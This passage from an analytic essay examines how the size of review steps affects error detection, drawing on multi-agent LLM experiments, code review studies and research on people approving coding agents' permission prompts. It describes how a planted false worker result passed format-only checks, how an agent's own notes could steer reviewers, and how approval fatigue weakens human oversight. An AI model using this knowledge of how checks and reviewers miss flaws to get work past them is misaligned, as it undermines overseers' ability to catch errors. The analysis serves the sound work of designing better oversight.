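An accident during the study was more informative about handoffs than the planned comparison. In the first version, Santos forgot to list the invoice amounts among the inputs for the last decision. Under some arrangements, an earlier worker happened to repeat the amounts in its results, which hid the mistake. With two workers this didn't happen, and every case that needed an amount failed. Santos corrected the list and reran the whole comparison. If the mistake had gone unnoticed, Santos would have attributed the failures to the number of workers rather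 than to the incomplete list.

In another test, Santos replaced one worker's result with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible but incorrect rule. Accuracy fell to about 41% with one worker, 35% with two or three and 31% with five. Around nine in ten of these runs still passed the checks, because the checks covered format and consistency, not whether a result was true. Later workers also took results as fact once they had passed the checks. A reviewer may do the same with a sheet marked "approved."

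The study's highest accuracy, 88%, came from a single worker. Santos had forced its first attempt to time out. The control program then restarted it, and it used almost three times as many tokens as usual. Santos suggests that it benefited from several complete attempts, filtered by the checks. The result was unexpected and the study was small, but something similar happened with GPT-5-mini, where repeated reviews of a whole proof did about as well as reviews of smaller pieces.

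The best arrangement may also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) has AI systems write programs along with proofs that the programs work. With Gemini 3, splitting the job into subgoals clearly beat a single agent working in sequence, but the single agent did better with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

### What carries over to review

Having several reviewers check the same step independently resembles voting among agents, but a hospital shouldn't combine the reviewers' verdicts by vote. Voting works in MAKER because most agents get each move right. *DIANOIA* points out that voting makes the result worse when fewer than half of the answers to a problem are correct. Reviewers may well miss a subtle flaw more often than they catch it, so the rule from the proof reviews, rejecting on a single reported flaw, suits a hospital better.

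Losing information at a handoff is like reviewing without context, and Anchan and Sen's method for measuring the handoff tax may be more useful here than their results. They had agents continue the same ledger twice, once with the full history and once with only a note. A hospital could do the same with reviewers, showing some of them action 41 along with the first 40 actions and others only the sheet for action 41.

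Agreement among agents is weak evidence that a plan is good. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests using a small set of cases with trusted answers to decide how to combine verdicts. For plan review, those cases could be old plans whose flaws are already known.

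Even if agents are perfectly independent, their agreement doesn't show that the prompt they were given is right. The strategy in MAKER's prompt is correct for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the agents could follow it correctly for all 2,097,151 moves, each of them legal, and still move the whole tower to the second peg instead of the third.

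## Records from software development

Code review tools have logged millions of reviews of real work, far more than any experiment has covered. But nobody assigned the sizes of the code changes. Nobody planted defects in them either, so the logs record only the defects that reviewers found.

### The 200-line rule

SmartBear, a company that sells a code review tool, advises reviewing fewer than 200 lines of code at a time, and never more than 400. The rule comes from its own study at Cisco, completed in May 2006 and described in an article for CM Crossroads. Over ten months, 50 developers used SmartBear's tool to review every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software, doing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in total. The average review covered 1,280 lines, well above the limit, though a few very large changes could account for much of that average.

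SmartBear found that reviewers caught far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review exceeded 200 lines. It advises reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after an hour. SmartBear derives the one-hour limit from its limits on size and speed, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take an hour, and adds that many other studies support it.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* gives details from the full report that make the 200-line limit look less certain. SmartBear didn't fully trust the defect counts in its database, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects in their discussions. A defect was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. SmartBear found no defects in 61% of these reviews, which leaves about 117 that had any.

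A small change can also reach a high defect density much more easily than a large one. One defect in 20 lines is 50 per 1,000 lines, and a 1,000-line change would need 50 defects to match that. The highest points on such a chart will therefore tend to be small changes, even if size has no effect on how well people review.

Conley also notes that reviewers found defects at a fairly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. SmartBear puts the rate at around 15 defects. The table shows how a constant rate would affect defect density.

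| Size of change | Time spent | Defects found | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 30 minutes | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 lines | 60 minutes | 15 | 15 |
| 1,000 lines | 150 minutes | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In this example, the density falls because the reviewer spends less time on each line, not because a large change is harder to judge. Splitting the 1,000 lines into five changes would help only if the reviewer then spent half an hour on each. The reviewer may well do so, which would be a good reason to split, but setting aside more time for the undivided change would bring the same benefit.

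The advice on speed has a similar weakness. If two reviewers each find 15 defects an hour, the one who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and the one who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The slower reviewer looks more thorough and does miss fewer defects per line, but this is again because they spend more time on each line.

In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. SmartBear thought authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers might have checked only what the notes pointed to. Either could explain the low count. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and preferred the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Conley found the second more believable and wanted to know how often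 reviewers found defects in lines that had notes, which SmartBear didn't report.

### What fewer comments can mean

In a larger study at Microsoft, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird measured how useful review comments were. They first had seven developers rate 145 comments on their own changes, then labelled another 844 themselves. They trained a program on these labels and applied it to about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment. It classified 65.5% of the comments as useful, and in tests it got about one in six wrong.

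The share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. In slides on the same data, Czerwonka describes the share as stable and predictable below about 20 files. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may skim large changes and so ask more questions and report problems that aren't there.

A large change can get more useful comments than a small one even when a lower share of its comments are useful. Suppose a small change gets 4 comments, 3 of them useful, and a large one gets 20, 12 of them useful. The share falls from 75% to 60%, but the large change gets four times as many useful comments.

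Familiarity may also explain part of the fall. When reviewers had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments were useful, compared with 32% to 37% for first-time reviewers. A change to 30 files is more likely than a change to two to include a file that is new to the reviewer. If unfamiliarity is the cause, splitting the change wouldn't help unless each part went to someone who knew its files. The hospital therefore has a reason to consider who reviews a step as well as how large it is.

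In about nine million code reviews at Google from January 2014 to July 2016, the median change had 24 lines. Developers typically waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. The shorter wait is a good reason to prefer small changes, whether or not reviewers catch more in them. The average number of comments rose with the size of the change, up to 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per 100 lines. It fell for larger changes, many of which contained automatically generated code or large deletions.

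Routine edits, such as renaming a field, can lower the number of comments per line without causing more misses. Suppose one change has 100 new lines with five defects, and the reviewer finds three of them. Another change has 100 new lines with five defects, plus 900 lines that only rename a field, and its reviewer finds four. The number of defects found per 1,000 lines falls from 30 in the first change to 4 in the second, but the share of defects missed also falls, from 40% to 20%.

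Several factors affect both the size of a change and the number of comments it receives. A new employee may get small tasks and a lot of advice. An urgent repair may be a few lines long and get a colleague's approval within a minute. Some changes are short because they are difficult, and they attract many comments for the same reason. These factors bias the logs in different directions, so it is hard to say whether the effect of size is larger or smaller than it appears. Di Biase and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both groups the same code.

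Most of what reviewers find isn't very serious either. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three-quarters didn't affect how the software visibly worked, and fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. A reviewer could find many such defects in a small change and still miss one that puts laboratory results in the wrong chart.

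Researchers at Microsoft once argued that reviews often fail to find bugs, since only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this percentage doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. If 15 comments out of 100 point to real defects, the reviewer may have caught 15 out of 16 defects or 15 out of 150.

### The dispute over module size

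Software researchers have also argued about the best size for a module, a separately written part of a program. They asked how many faults a module contains rather than how many a reviewer misses, but the arguments are similar. Small modules are easier to understand, but having more of them means more connections between modules.

In 1984, Basili and Perricone reported that small modules in a Fortran project had more faults per line than large ones, which seemed to conflict with what programmers had learned about dividing programs into small parts. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, reproduces their figures of 16 faults per 1,000 lines in modules of up to 50 lines and 6.4 in the largest modules.

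Hatton (1997) argued in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection* that medium-sized modules were the most reliable for their size. He attributed this to the limits of short-term memory, since a programmer can't keep all of a large module in mind. With a very small module, the programmer doesn't mentally rehearse how it connects to its neighbours, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Software errors and working memory*. A reviewer who sees only action 41 of the hospital plan is in a similar position.

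Malaiya turned the idea into a formula. Some faults come from the connections between modules, such as a wrong assumption that one module makes about another, and he assumed that every module has the same number of these, a. Other faults come from single instructions, and their density rises with module size because each instruction can interact with more of the others. For a module of s lines,

fault density = a/s + b + c·s.

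The density is lowest when s = √(a/c), which has the same form as the best step size for reviewing a chain. With invented values of a = 0.5 faults per module and c = 0.00001, the best size would be about 224 lines. The assumptions produce an optimum at a middle size, so the formula isn't evidence that real programs have one.

The sizes researchers proposed varied a lot. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists claims of 83 statements or 225 lines for Ada, 100 to 150 lines for Pascal and Fortran, 400 for one assembly language and 877 for Jovial. Some difference between languages is reasonable, but the two Ada figures are also far apart, even allowing for the different units.

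The 225-line figure also rests on little data. According to the blog The Shape of Code, it comes from sorting 137 Ada packages into eight groups by size and choosing the group with the lowest density. The analysis left out the 62% of packages without errors, which makes small packages look worse, because a 50-line package with one error already has 20 per 1,000 lines. (The blog gives an average of 1.8 errors per 1,000 lines for the best group, whose packages had 159 to 251 lines. That can't be right if each had at least one error, since one error in 251 lines is already 4 per 1,000, so some detail of this account must be wrong.)

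### How dividing by size creates a size effect

In a report that became a journal article in 2002, El Emam and colleagues argued that the high fault density of small modules was an artefact of dividing by size. If every module had two faults, whatever its size, the smaller modules would still have the higher fault density.

| Lines in the module | Faults | Faults per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 40 |
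| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 4 |

The number of faults doesn't depend on size, but a graph of fault density against size slopes steeply downwards because density is the number of faults divided by size.

El Emam and colleagues use smoking to illustrate the problem. The death rate from lung cancer rises with the number of packs smoked per day. But dividing the death rate by the number of packs produces a U-shaped graph, which seems to show that about three-quarters of a pack a day is the safest amount and that the lightest smokers face the highest risk.

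Fault density is a reasonable measure for choosing a size, because someone dividing a program or a plan has a fixed amount to divide and wants the fewest faults in total. But the records don't show that size causes the difference in density. They compare modules that did different jobs, and nobody split one module into ten and counted its faults again. Even if 50-line and 500-line modules each had two faults, splitting a 500-line module into ten wouldn't necessarily produce twenty.

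The artefact doesn't explain every falling density curve. Density would be flat if faults grew in proportion to size, so a falling density shows that faults grow more slowly than size. Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of relative defect proneness*, found this pattern in ten open-source products and concluded that smaller modules are proportionally more prone to defects. El Emam had helped dismiss earlier evidence for the same claim. The newer result is harder to dismiss, but it still compares different modules.

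Fenton and Neil offered a different explanation in 1999, which El Emam and colleagues summarise. Difficult problems lead to large modules, and if testers spend little effort on these modules, many faults stay hidden and the recorded density is low. El Emam and colleagues reply that several of the studies also counted faults that appeared after release. Faults that testers missed would tend to appear then, so light testing can't easily explain a low density in both periods.

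Hatton's theory also predicts a sharp rise in faults once a module no longer fits in short-term memory. El Emam and colleagues tested this on three systems with 83, 174 and 69 classes (modules in object-oriented programs). For each system, they compared a statistical model in which the risk of a fault rises smoothly with class size with a model that adds a threshold. Adding the threshold made no difference in any of the three systems. They call this result unambiguous, although a modest threshold could probably go undetected in systems this small. The result is still a reason to doubt that a reviewer's performance would drop sharply beyond some step size.

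The same problem with density can mislead anyone who uses review records to find the best step size. Suppose each reviewer of the hospital plan writes two comments on every step out of habit. With 60 steps there are 120 comments, or two per action. With 5 steps there are 10, or one for every six actions. The reviewers with small steps seem twelve times as thorough, although their habit has nothing to do with the flaws in the plan. Counting the flaws that remain in the whole plan, including those in steps where nobody objected, avoids this problem.

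### Reviewing what AI agents write and do

The records above come from 2016 or earlier, when people wrote almost all the code. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. An agent can write 2,000 lines in one go. Reading them at 400 lines an hour takes five hours, so a team that follows SmartBear's rules would need at least five sittings and would have to decide where to divide the change.

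An agent can also add notes to its own changes with almost no effort. If SmartBear was right, notes helped at Cisco because writing them made authors recheck their work. An agent's notes are not evidence that it rechecked its work, and they could still steer a reviewer towards the parts they mention.

Records of people supervising agents cover the smallest possible steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

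The approval rate can't show how common this is. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user reads them all and rejects the 10 dangerous ones, along with 60 others they don't want. Another reads nothing and rejects 70 at random, which stops fewer than one dangerous request on average. Both approve 93%. A user who approved everything would still be right about whether a request was dangerous 99% of the time.

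A high approval rate limits how many bad requests a user can have caught. If 100 of 1,000 requests deserved rejection, a user who rejected 70 missed at least 30. But Anthropic would need a separate estimate of how many requests are bad to use the rate this way. Its later experiment with planted commands measured attention much more directly.

As users gain experience, they also approve fewer individual actions in advance but step in more often while the agent works. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rises above 40% by about 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%.

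*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual shift as growing trust, but adds that part of it may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves. The rise in interruptions is hard to interpret, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since anyone who had a bad experience early on may have stopped using the tool before then.
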